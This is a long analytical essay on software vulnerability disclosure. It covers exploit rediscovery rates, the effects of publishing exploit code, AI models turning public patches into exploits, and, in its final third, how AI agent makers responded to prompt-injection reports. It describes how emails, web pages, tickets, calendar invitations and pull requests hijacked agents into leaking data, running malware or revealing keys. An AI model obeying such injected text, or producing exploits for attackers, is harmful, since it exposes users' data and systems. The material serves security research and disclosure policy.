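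For a flaw that nobody is attacking yet, the harm of publication depends partly on how likely others are to find it themselves. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities. RAND estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Logan Brown, whose company sells exploits, told Motherboard that in his experience they lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most.

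Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher estimate in the same year. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in products including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

Both estimates could be right. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products in which many researchers were seeking the same rewards, which made it more likely that two of them would find the same flaw.

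Suppose a researcher knows of 100 secret software flaws. Outsiders would find about six of them within a year by RAND's figure, or about 20 by the higher estimate. Some of those outsiders would be honest researchers who would report the flaws. If vendors had not fixed the flaws by then, publishing all 100 would mostly tell attackers things they would not have learned that year. It would also tell every other gang about any flaw that one gang had already rediscovered.

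Language models have probably made these estimates too low. Far more people can now search for flaws, and those who run the same model on the same code are likely to find many of the same ones, whereas human experts may each examine different parts of a program. The old figures may still be about right for flaws that take months of specialised work to find, or that only an unreleased model can find, but they are unreliable for flaws that anyone can find with a cheap subscription.

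Vendors can use the same models. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 in July 2025. The Next Web reports that Google staff had found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. A vendor that rediscovers a flaw can repair it before an attacker finds it.

Publishing a flaw does less harm the sooner attackers would have found it themselves. If they would find it within a month, publishing it in the third week gives them about one extra week to exploit it. If they would take five years to find it and the vendor has no fix, publishing it could give them most of those five years.

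Researchers often argue that attackers would have found a flaw anyway, which used to be almost impossible to check. For some flaws, researchers can now test this by giving widely available models the same code without hints and measuring how often the models find the flaw. If the models don't find it, researchers should be more hesitant to make the argument.

### When better detection looks like more attacks

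Defenders also learn what to look for when an exploit is published. Antivirus companies write signatures, which are patterns that identify a particular attack, and investigators search their logs for that attack. Suppose criminals attack the photo viewer 1,000 times a month both before and after an exploit becomes public. If defenders recognise 1% of the attacks before publication and 60% afterwards, recorded attacks rise from 10 to 600 a month, even though the actual number of attacks hasn't changed.

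Some studies deal with this problem better than others. Arora and colleagues stored the honeypots' traffic and later searched it, finding some attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time. Bilge and Dumitras also searched past data, but only for files that Symantec had since identified, so they would have missed any attack that Symantec never noticed. Mitra and Ransbotham relied on alerts from the firms' detection systems. If full disclosure led security companies to write signatures sooner, attacks would seem to start sooner even if they did not. Earlier signatures are a less likely explanation for the attacks also ending sooner, so that finding is more convincing.

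Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. The number of exploited vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list rose sharply from 2024. Garrity links this rise to WordPress security companies, which had begun giving CVEs to far more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Attackers may well have been exploiting such flaws for years before the flaws had CVEs.

At worst, a record-keeper mistakes the publication of an exploit for an attack. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first ran their analysis in October 2026, 40% of their exploitation dates were actually the days when someone posted an exploit to a public archive. Anyone using those dates to study how quickly attackers adopt published exploits would have wrongly found that they do so instantly. Correcting the mistake reduced the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

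Detection can also miss real attacks. Attackers read security research too, and can alter an exploit so that the new signature doesn't match it. Honeypots seldom record attackers who pick their victims carefully.

Some of these problems would be fairly easy to fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy want catalogues to give the date of the first observed attack separately from the date of listing. Companies that run honeypots could also keep their old traffic and search it whenever a researcher publishes a new technique. If the same attack turns up in traffic from before publication, at least some attackers did not learn it from the researcher.

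## What releasing working exploit code adds

Supporters of publishing working exploit code think it helps defenders more than attackers, and critics think the opposite. The argument changed in 2026 because AI models can now often write the exploit themselves once they have seen the patch.

### The case for publishing code and the case against

*Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, defends publication from the perspective of a developer who builds protections. It argues that once everyone has had reasonable time to patch, a full exploit is the best test of whether a system is still vulnerable. An exploit that works shows the flaw is still there, though one that fails doesn't prove the flaw is gone, because an unrelated protection may have stopped it. The author admits to lacking the skill to write an exploit from even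 a detailed description, and thinks many other developers who build defences lack it too. The author also values exploits as teaching material, since developers who have studied many of them can design protections that block a whole group of attacks.

Without published exploit code, users often have little to test with. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, looked at the public patches for 26,803 vulnerabilities and found that 70.2% of them included no test files. Security companies also use published exploits to write detection rules, and testers hired to attack a company's own network use them to show managers that a danger is real.

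Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, regretted that nobody can share exploit tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics think the risks are greater. Ed Bellis, chief technology officer of Kenna Security, said that releasing exploit code harms defenders. Wade Baker of the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, said that attacks become faster and cheaper once exploit code is added to hacking tools. That would lower the cost C in Allodi and colleagues' investment model.

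Both sides accept that attackers read what researchers publish. They disagree about how much work exploit code saves attackers and how many defenders use it.

### How much published code works

Much exploit code doesn't work as published. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public databases and found at least one for only 21.1% of CVEs. They then asked researchers with several years of security experience to reproduce 150 flaws that had reports.

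Using only the published material, the researchers reproduced 42 of the 150 flaws (28%). They reproduced another 76 by adding their own knowledge and tools, and never reproduced the remaining 32. The most common obstacle was essential information missing from the report. Very few reports explained how to tell whether the exploit had worked.

Some of the reports contained code, and others gave instructions to follow by hand. The researchers eventually reproduced 79 of the 83 flaws with code (95%), but only 39 of the 67 with instructions (58%). The flaws with code took them about three hours each on average, and the others took five and a half. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what code adds, though the two groups of flaws may also have differed in difficulty. It suggests that code helps a skilled reader a good deal, but an attacker who can only run code written by others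 will often fail.

Exploit code can appear very early when a flaw attracts attackers. Kenna and Cyentia studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, and Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that more than half had public exploit code by the time they appeared in the CVE list. About a third had code before they had a patch. For ordinary flaws, which nobody attacks, code probably comes later or not at all.

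### Code released before and after a patch

In the same study, attackers got an average head start of 47 days when the code came out before the patch. Kenna and Cyentia followed with a much larger study in 2021. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, it used records of more than six billion vulnerabilities, counting each flaw once per affected device, on 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations. It combined these with attack records from the security company Fortinet and others, for CVEs published from 2017 to 2020.

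Cyentia studied whether publishing exploit code early makes organisations patch sooner and helps security companies recognise attacks sooner. The table combines Cyentia's figures with those in SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

| | Exploit code came first | Patch came first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to repair | 63 days | 53 days |
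| Repaired within 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Repaired within 6 months | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| Repaired within 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median time from patch to detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

According to Cyentia's own summary, attacks also began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* instead describes the 98 days as the time during which attackers reached more computers than defenders repaired, but Cyentia's summary is safer to rely on.

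These figures are evidence against the idea that publishing an exploit before the patch gets users to patch sooner. They are weaker evidence that it slows users down, because the share of systems repaired never differed by more than three percentage points between the two groups of flaws, and the groups were probably different to begin with. Researchers often publish before a patch because the vendor has ignored them, and such a vendor may also be bad at getting patches to its customers.

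The same problem affects the detection figures. Some vendors brief security companies before releasing a patch, so that signatures are ready within days. When a researcher publishes an exploit without warning, security companies get no such briefing. The gap between 4 and 27 days may therefore reflect the lack of coordination more than the code. But the later signatures make it less likely that better detection explains the 98 days, a possibility the earlier study had raised.

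None of this tests the JKU author's recommendation to publish the code after people have had time to patch. Both columns of the table may include flaws whose code eventually became public. The most famous result, that exploit code is associated with 15 times as much exploitation, is the only one that compares flaws with code to flaws without it.

### Why the factor of 15 is not the effect of the code

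Cyentia's summary compares only flaws that attackers had exploited. Those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as the others, across six times as many organisations. SC Magazine took this to mean that flaws with public code were exploited 15 times more often than flaws without it, but the comparison leaves out flaws that were never exploited.

We can use Cyentia's other figures to work out the chance that attackers exploit a flaw at all. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of CVEs, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers had exploited one in five of the flaws with code (1.3 out of 6.5) and about one in 39 of those without (2.4 out of 93.5), a ratio of nearly eight. But about two-thirds of exploited flaws had no known public code, so attackers can manage without it, and some attacks don't need a program at all.

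We can't infer the effect of publishing an exploit from either ratio, because researchers and attackers prefer the same flaws. Dang and colleagues found proofs of concept for 4.1% of the flaws rated low in severity and 13.9% of those rated critical. Coverage was also highest for types of flaw that are easy to exploit and do serious damage, which are the qualities a criminal would look for.

Suppose 100 severe flaws attract 100 attacks each, 900 minor flaws attract two each, and publishing exploit code has no effect on these numbers. If researchers publish exploits for 50 of the severe flaws and 50 of the minor ones, the flaws with published code average 51 attacks and the rest average about seven. Publishing code would then appear to multiply attacks by about seven, even though it had no effect.

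A wave of attacks can also prompt researchers to write an exploit. Kenna and Cyentia found that exploits allowing an attacker to run programs on a remote machine saw 30 times the activity. This code may be especially useful to criminals, or they might have attacked such flaws anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing equally severe flaws in the same product, with and without published code.

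I still expect publishing exploit code to increase attacks somewhat, because people reproduced flaws much faster when they had code. The true increase is probably well below 15-fold.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft patched four flaws in Exchange Server, a program that organisations use to run their own email. Attackers were already using them. About a week later a researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof-of-concept exploit for them on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website. GitHub quickly took it down. By then at least ten groups of advanced attackers were exploiting the flaws, according to Dark Reading.

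Dark Reading called Jang's code the first fully functional exploit for the flaws to appear in public. Jang said he had deliberately posted a version that would not run correctly, to tease readers, but Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) cites a report that it needed only slight changes. Both descriptions may be fair, since an experienced programmer could presumably repair the code quickly, while a beginner might have given up.

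GitHub told CyberScoop that the code broke its rule against uploading "active" exploits. Jang replied that publishing it would make organisations patch. Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner, since it had left up exploits for other companies' products. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* also quotes Marcus Hutchins of the security company Kryptos Logic, who defended the removal and said that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' patched flaws too.

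*GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, from the security company Tenable, criticised the removal for stopping defenders from analysing the exploit while attackers kept breaking into servers. It added that it would be foolish to think the code was no longer available. That is true, but it undermines the criticism, because defenders could look for another copy too. The removal mainly affected attackers and defenders who would not look very hard. With so many servers still open, keeping the code from casual criminals for a week or two was probably worth the inconvenience to casual defenders. Jang's argument was also weaker than usual, because the attacks were already international news and an administrator who had ignored them was unlikely to act because of code on GitHub.

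The critics had a better point about who was deciding, since GitHub is owned by Microsoft, the vendor of Exchange, and had applied a rule that few researchers understood. GitHub asked for comments in April, and its new policies allow it to remove proof-of-concept exploits that are used in attacks (G5 Cyber Security, *GitHub’s new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks*). A rule based on actual attacks is easier to defend than one based on what the code could do. But it isn't obvious that the new rule would have covered Jang's code, because the groups attacking Exchange at the time already had exploits.

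### Real and fake exploits for React2Shell

Four years later, defenders had the opposite problem of too many supposed exploits. On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a flaw that let strangers run programs on some servers that used it. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

People began posting exploits on GitHub immediately. Almost all of the first ones were useless and written by AI, according to VulnCheck, a security company that checks exploits by hand before adding them to a public database. On the afternoon of 4 December, a user called maple3142 published one that worked. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that it worked by 4:30 pm Eastern time. The next day Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, published his own exploit, and a version appeared for Metasploit,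 a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking systems. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities at 10 am that day.

By noon on 10 December VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and rejected 127.

Fake exploits can harm defenders. An administrator who tries one on a vulnerable server will see it fail and may conclude that the server is safe. A security company may write a detection rule for an attack that could never succeed, and miss the real one. Maple3142's code gave everyone a working exploit to compare the fakes with, which is the strongest argument for publishing a reliable exploit once fake ones are circulating.

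But fake exploits waste attackers' time too, and the release of working code ended that. VulnCheck describes the release as the point when noise gave way to genuine exploit development. Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* predicted that the available code would lead to more widespread opportunistic attacks. CISA listed the flaw less than 18 hours after Rapid7's confirmation, but the listing doesn't show when the attacks began.

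Davidson released his exploit only after another working one was public, which seems a sensible rule for a discoverer. By then his code could add little to what attackers had, while defenders gained a version from the person who understood the flaw best. He could also have privately given security software makers a reliable test on the first day, which would have helped them deal with the fakes without helping attackers.

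### Exploits made from the repair

All of these disputes depend on the assumption that an attacker without the code has a lot of work to do. That was usually true even after a patch came out. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, but turning that change into an exploit took rare skill. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more.

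In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much AI had shortened the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit. They gave the company's models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' programs. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them without human help, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, for an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model at least triggered 13 of those.

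The Firefox test used that one component without the other protections of a full browser, and few people had access to Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) removed both limitations. The three and their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened a web page, and cost about $1,000 in computing.

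The whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost over $100,000, so a beginner could not simply have repeated it for $1,000. On the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has since patched. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

Smaller programs are much cheaper to attack. Tran and colleagues built a system that produces proofs of concept from patches to JavaScript packages, which are reusable pieces of code for building websites. With a recent model it succeeded on up to 85.3% of the flaws, and no version of the system cost more than 25 cents per flaw on average. Some of the flaws were years old, so exploits for them may have been in the models' training data. Tran and colleagues intended the system for defenders who need to test their repairs, but an attacker could use the same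 approach. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed for this purpose.

### Embargoes with a visible repair

Open-source projects are especially exposed because they usually fix flaws in code that anyone can read. Users may get the fixed version weeks later, and an announcement may come later still. Some maintainers make the fix without mentioning security and hope nobody notices.

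Tran and colleagues measured the time between a patch becoming public and the publication of the flaw's CVE. The patch came first in 97.1% of their 26,803 cases. The median gap was 18 days, and the average was 147 because a minority of patches went unannounced for a very long time. The sample includes only flaws whose CVE records link to a patch on GitHub, so it doesn't cover closed products. In the open-source projects it does cover, an attacker who watches for patches typically has more than two weeks before most users learn there is anything to install.

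In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy thought he saw this happen in minutes. He maintains cohttp, a library for building web servers, and had received a private report of a flaw found using AI. He posted a fix publicly so that others could check it, expecting to release it within a week or two. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), he writes that probes matching the flaw reached his own website within about ten minutes. His AI agent had needed less than a minute to build an exploit for a test server.

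The ten-minute timing may be a coincidence, because automated scanners try common kinds of attack on websites all day, and this was a common kind of flaw. Comparing the probes with the site's logs from earlier weeks would show whether they were new. A probe also doesn't show that an attack succeeded. The result from Madhavapeddy's agent is more worrying, because the agent found the flaw from a rough idea of the problem, without seeing the fix. He also cites a flaw in marimo, a programming tool. Attackers first tried to exploit it nine hours after the developers announced it, although no exploit code was public, so withholding the code gave users little time.

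Schneier (2026) relayed the warning in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, along with the programmer Simon Willison's comment that such speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. Some maintainers had already changed their habits. In April Jeremy Stanley wrote on Openwall that he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary. He also set out an objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying anyone could use one to find the same flaw is like saying anyone could find it with enough time and money. That objection was fair in April for difficult flaws, but it is weak when an agent can exploit a flaw in under a minute.

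The year's largest embargo on vulnerability details failed in October. In August, two security companies, Calif and Wiz, used AI to find ways to take over servers running PHP, the language behind around 70% of websites. Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, but the PHP project did not acknowledge them until 21 September, according to a timeline reproduced in Willison (2026). The fix changed about 200 files and came out on 21 October.

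Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes how information about the flaws leaked on 20 and 21 October. The CVE numbers appeared on forums, Calif published a video of its working exploit by mistake, and another company released software that already contained the fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first exploitation attempts date from 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. The leaks can't explain the attempts on the 17th, so either someone had shared the information earlier or someone else had found the flaws.

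Even so, I don't think the embargo was a mistake. It lasted about eight weeks from Wiz's report to the first known exploitation attempts, and publishing in August would have left most of the web vulnerable with no patch to install. PHP took a month to acknowledge the report, and that delay is much harder to defend.

Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep security repairs private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them fast. This would have protected Madhavapeddy's users, but he would have lost the extra checking he sought by posting his repair publicly. A project can instead show a private repair to a larger group, though each extra person could leak it.

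Whether a researcher should publish an exploit now depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to exploit. If a cheap model can produce an exploit from the public patch, withholding the code delays attackers by hours or days, and defenders can use the same model to make their own test. Some flaws are still much harder. Mythos Preview built no exploit from ten of the 18 Firefox patches, and GLM 5.3 never got into Chrome. Publishing working code for such a flaw still saves attackers a great deal of work, particularly when the flaw affects industrial or medical equipment that its owners may not be able to patch for months.

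## How makers of AI agents respond to public demonstrations

A report of a flaw in an AI agent, like the one about the photo viewer, begins with a private message to the vendor. The vendor may then fix the agent for every user overnight, release an update that users have to install, or reply that the agent is working as intended.

### From private report to outcome

In January 2025 Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. The attacker's email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately.

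Microsoft took nearly five months to finish protecting Copilot from a zero-click attack. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a fix was ready by April, but engineers then found further flaws. Microsoft had tried to block the attack's routes through each affected application, but this failed partly because the AI behaved unpredictably. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* dates the final repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. SecurityWeek reported that the company published an advisory with a CVE on 11 June and told customers they did not need to do anything.

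Microsoft took five months to fix Copilot, which is slow, but users then got the fix immediately, whereas Nappa and colleagues measured delays of weeks for ordinary programs. Attackers also had no patch to study, because both the old and new versions of Copilot ran on Microsoft's machines.

Many coding agents run on the programmer's own computer, so users have to install updates themselves. On 7 July 2025, AimLabs, Aim's research team, told the maker of the coding agent Cursor that outside text could make the agent run an attacker's programs. Cursor had a patch a day later, according to CyberScoop, but every earlier version remained vulnerable. Cursor responded far faster than Microsoft, but a user who didn't install the update could have stayed exposed for longer than any Copilot customer.

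Other reports do not lead to a fix. In October 2024 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make Claude download and run malware while it was operating a computer. Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, says that Anthropic closed his report as "Informative" because its disclaimer already described the risk. Cursor similarly told the security company Zenity, which had hijacked its agent through a support ticket, that this was a known issue, and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content.

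These replies have some merit. People use such agents because they read outside text and act on it, and a vendor can't remove that ability without removing much of the product. But the advice is hard to follow. A programmer who connects Cursor to a company's support tickets can't check every ticket first, since reading them is the agent's job.

### Nine demonstrations and their repairs

The table gives the history of nine public demonstrations from 2025 and 2026.

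| Product and demonstration | Reported | Published | Repaired | CVE | Did users have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | May 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | No |
| Gemini, calendar invitations | February 2025 | August 2025 | Before publication | None known | No |
| Salesforce Einstein, Zenity | By early May 2025 | August 2025 | 11 July 2025 | None known | No |
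| ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, Zenity | Unclear | August 2025 | By 8 August 2025 | None known | No |
| Cursor with support tickets, Zenity | Unclear | August 2025 | No, closed as a known issue | None known | Yes |
| Cursor, AimLabs | 7 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 8 July 2025 | CVE-2025-54135 | Yes |
| Perplexity's Comet browser | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 27 July and 13 August 2025, incompletely | None known | Unclear |
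| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | April 2026 | Partly, before publication | None | Yes |
| Cursor, malicious projects | About December 2025 | July 2026 | Not by publication | None known | Yes |

Zenity presented its attacks at Black Hat in August 2025. In one, an attacker who knew only a person's email address could take over that person's ChatGPT and search their connected Google Drive. mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a blog post by Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury, gives the status of each attack. OpenAI paid a $1,111 bounty for the ChatGPT report, and Microsoft paid $8,000 for one about Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The post lists both as fixed, meaning only that the injection Zenity had used no longer worked.

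The Salesforce case shows how badly companies and researchers can communicate. Zenity made Salesforce's Einstein assistant change customers' email addresses so that their messages went through the attacker's server. Salesforce replied that its engineers were working on a fix, declined to say when it would be ready, and closed the ticket. On 8 August, Bargury's post still gave this as the attack's status. But The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw on 11 July. Either nobody had told Zenity or the post was out of date, so Salesforce's customers may have worried about a flaw that no longer existed.

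Some repairs did not last. Researchers in Israel used calendar invitations to make Gemini, Google's assistant, operate devices in a victim's home. They told Google in February 2025, and Google added protections before they published in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that by January 2026 a company called Miggo Security had again hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations. The two attacks may have differed in detail, but they exposed Gemini users to much the same danger.

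Perplexity had a similar problem with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that text on a web page could make the agent act in the user's other accounts. Perplexity released a repair within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A second repair seemed to work on 13 August. Brave published its findings a week later, then tested again, found remaining gaps, and sent a new report. A server-side fix can be fast, but a few successful tests are weak evidence that it works when the product relies on a language model.

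### Two disputes over coding agents and a browser extension

The longest delay in the table concerns a flaw that did not depend on fooling a model. The security company Mindgard found that Cursor would run an attacker's program from a project folder without any action by the user. The bug-reporting service HackerOne reproduced and confirmed the flaw, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Cursor then released nearly 200 versions without fixing it. Mindgard decided to publish the details after seven months without engagement from the vendor, according to its *Cursor 0day*.

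Cursor responded through the press, telling The Stack in *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* that problems depending on malicious input already present "generally fall outside our bug bounty scope". Mindgard replied, correctly, that a bounty programme's rules determine who gets paid and have no bearing on whether customers are safe. Programmers often open other people's projects, and few would expect this alone to start a stranger's program. Cursor also had the means to fix the flaw, since SpaceX had bought it for $60 billion the month before.

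In the same month, Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work on web pages. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another extension could make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar, because Anthropic's extension did not check that a click came from the user. If the user had switched off approval requests, Claude could do this silently. Here too the fault was in ordinary software around the model, so a vendor should be able to remove it completely.

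Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check unfamiliar code for security problems. Text in the code made the agents run malicious programs. The institute argues that vendors can't fix this in the model itself, and it advises governments not to use such agents for cyber defence. The demonstration was therefore aimed at the people who buy agents, and a patch would not have resolved the institute's objection.

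### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the project's page on his site, says vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, and that he also wanted to hold unresponsive vendors to account. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. One covers research agents in general, and another covers an experimental virus that spreads through coding agents. The other 27 concern 15 named products, so the series is a small but useful sample of how vendors behave.

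| What happened to the reported flaws | Products |
|---|---|
| Repaired before publication | Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer, Amp Code, Cursor, Anthropic's Filesystem server |
| Repaired on the day of publication | GitHub Copilot |
| Repaired by December 2025, exact date unclear | ChatGPT |
| No known repair | Devin, Google Jules |
| Unclear | ChatGPT Codex, OpenHands, Windsurf, Manus, AWS Kiro, Cline |

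At most one vendor, OpenAI, is known to have fixed its product after publication. The table lists one outcome per product, even where outcomes varied between flaws. Amazon, for example, fixed at least two of the three flaws that Rehberger reported in its coding agent.

The count probably makes vendors look more responsive than they were. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, read the first half of the series and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days, so some of the six products in the last row were probably still vulnerable when Rehberger published. Willison noticed that fixing most of these flaws would have made the product much less useful.

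Some vendors fixed flaws within two weeks. Rehberger told Anthropic on 26 May that Claude Code could leak a programmer's data through commands it could run without asking. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, fixed it by 6 June and gave it a CVE. Amazon took 12 days to fix a flaw that let an attacker run programs. In both cases the vendor could remove particular commands from the list the agent could run freely, which is much easier than teaching a model to ignore malicious text.

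Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was at the other extreme. Rehberger found that a web page could make Devin install malware. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection So That* says that Cognition acknowledged his report in April 2025 but did not answer his later questions. He published his findings after more than 120 days.

Google's Jules inherited a flaw from the Gemini models it runs on, which follow instructions written in characters that people can't see. Rehberger first reported the problem to Google in February 2024. According to his slides, Google had not addressed it in the model by December 2025, so every developer who built on Gemini had to filter out the characters separately.

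### Aonan Guan's three bounties

Makers of AI agents sometimes pay a researcher for reporting a flaw but do not warn the people at risk. In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan told Anthropic about a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. A stranger could propose a change containing hostile text that made the agent reveal the project's secret keys. An attacker with those keys might be able to alter the project's code or run up bills in its owner's name.

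Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal its most sensitive keys, and Guan showed that it could. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that in November the company raised the attack's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. Anthropic also added a warning to the tool's documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted changes.

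Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University then hijacked two more agents on GitHub. Google paid $1,337 for the report on its Gemini agent. In the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan got past three extra layers of protection, including a firewall. GitHub first called the attack a known issue that it could not reproduce. In March 2026 it paid $500 and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but classified the problem as a known design limitation.

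None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan made the attacks public in April 2026, and none of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

The repairs were also limited. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google gave its agent more instructions to be careful but left it with the same tools. Anthropic removed one tool instead of limiting its agent to the few it needed. Guan believed a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, though he had not tried a complete one after the change.

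The companies' silence mattered most to people using old versions. Many projects on GitHub "pin" their tools, which means they keep running one exact version until somebody changes it. This is normally good security practice, because an attacker who takes over a tool can't slip a malicious update into the project. But a pinned project doesn't get fixes automatically either, and Guan said he knew some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. Their scanning software could not alert them without a CVE. Anthropic's new warning would reach people who read the documentation before installing the tool, but someone who had installed it in September had no particular reason to read the documentation again.

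If a reworded attack also works on the latest version, the vendor has no safe version to recommend. That makes a CVE harder to justify, but the vendor should still warn owners. An advisory could have told them to require approval before the agent looks at a stranger's changes, as Anthropic's documentation already recommended. Anthropic and Microsoft had also assigned CVEs to other attacks that began with prompt injection, including EchoLeak.

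The bounties also seem low. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it considered critical, while Microsoft had paid Zenity $8,000. A researcher who expects $100 and no public advisory has good reason to seek recognition at a conference instead.

Publication did not end this type of problem. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee Security presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could expose secret keys at the August 2026 conference. People with no access rights to a project could get Claude Code to run. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed, according to *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026).

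### What 264 vendors say they accept

The most systematic evidence on vendors' policies comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They started with a list of 264 AI companies from the research firm Gartner. To find each company's rules on reporting flaws, they checked its website, the main bug bounty platforms and a standard file that websites can use to publish security contacts.

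The study found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid rewards for reports, and 16% had a formal programme without rewards. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 8% of companies that make AI models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms.

Only 48 companies (18%) addressed AI security in their policies. A company whose policy omits it may still accept a report. For example, Cursor had repaired some flaws that involved prompt injection, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. But a researcher can't know in advance whether such a company will treat a report as a serious flaw or close it as expected behaviour.

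Of the 264 companies in the study, only 14 had policies that mentioned prompt injection by name. Ten of those policies accepted it as in scope and four excluded it. The study's figure of 71% in scope is therefore a share of those 14 policies, and the ten that accepted it represent about 4% of all the companies.

Whether a policy accepted a flaw depended heavily on how it described the flaw. When policies described flaws by their result, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted them in 91% of cases. Jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its own safety rules, was in scope in only three of the 11 policies that mentioned it. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That argument doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

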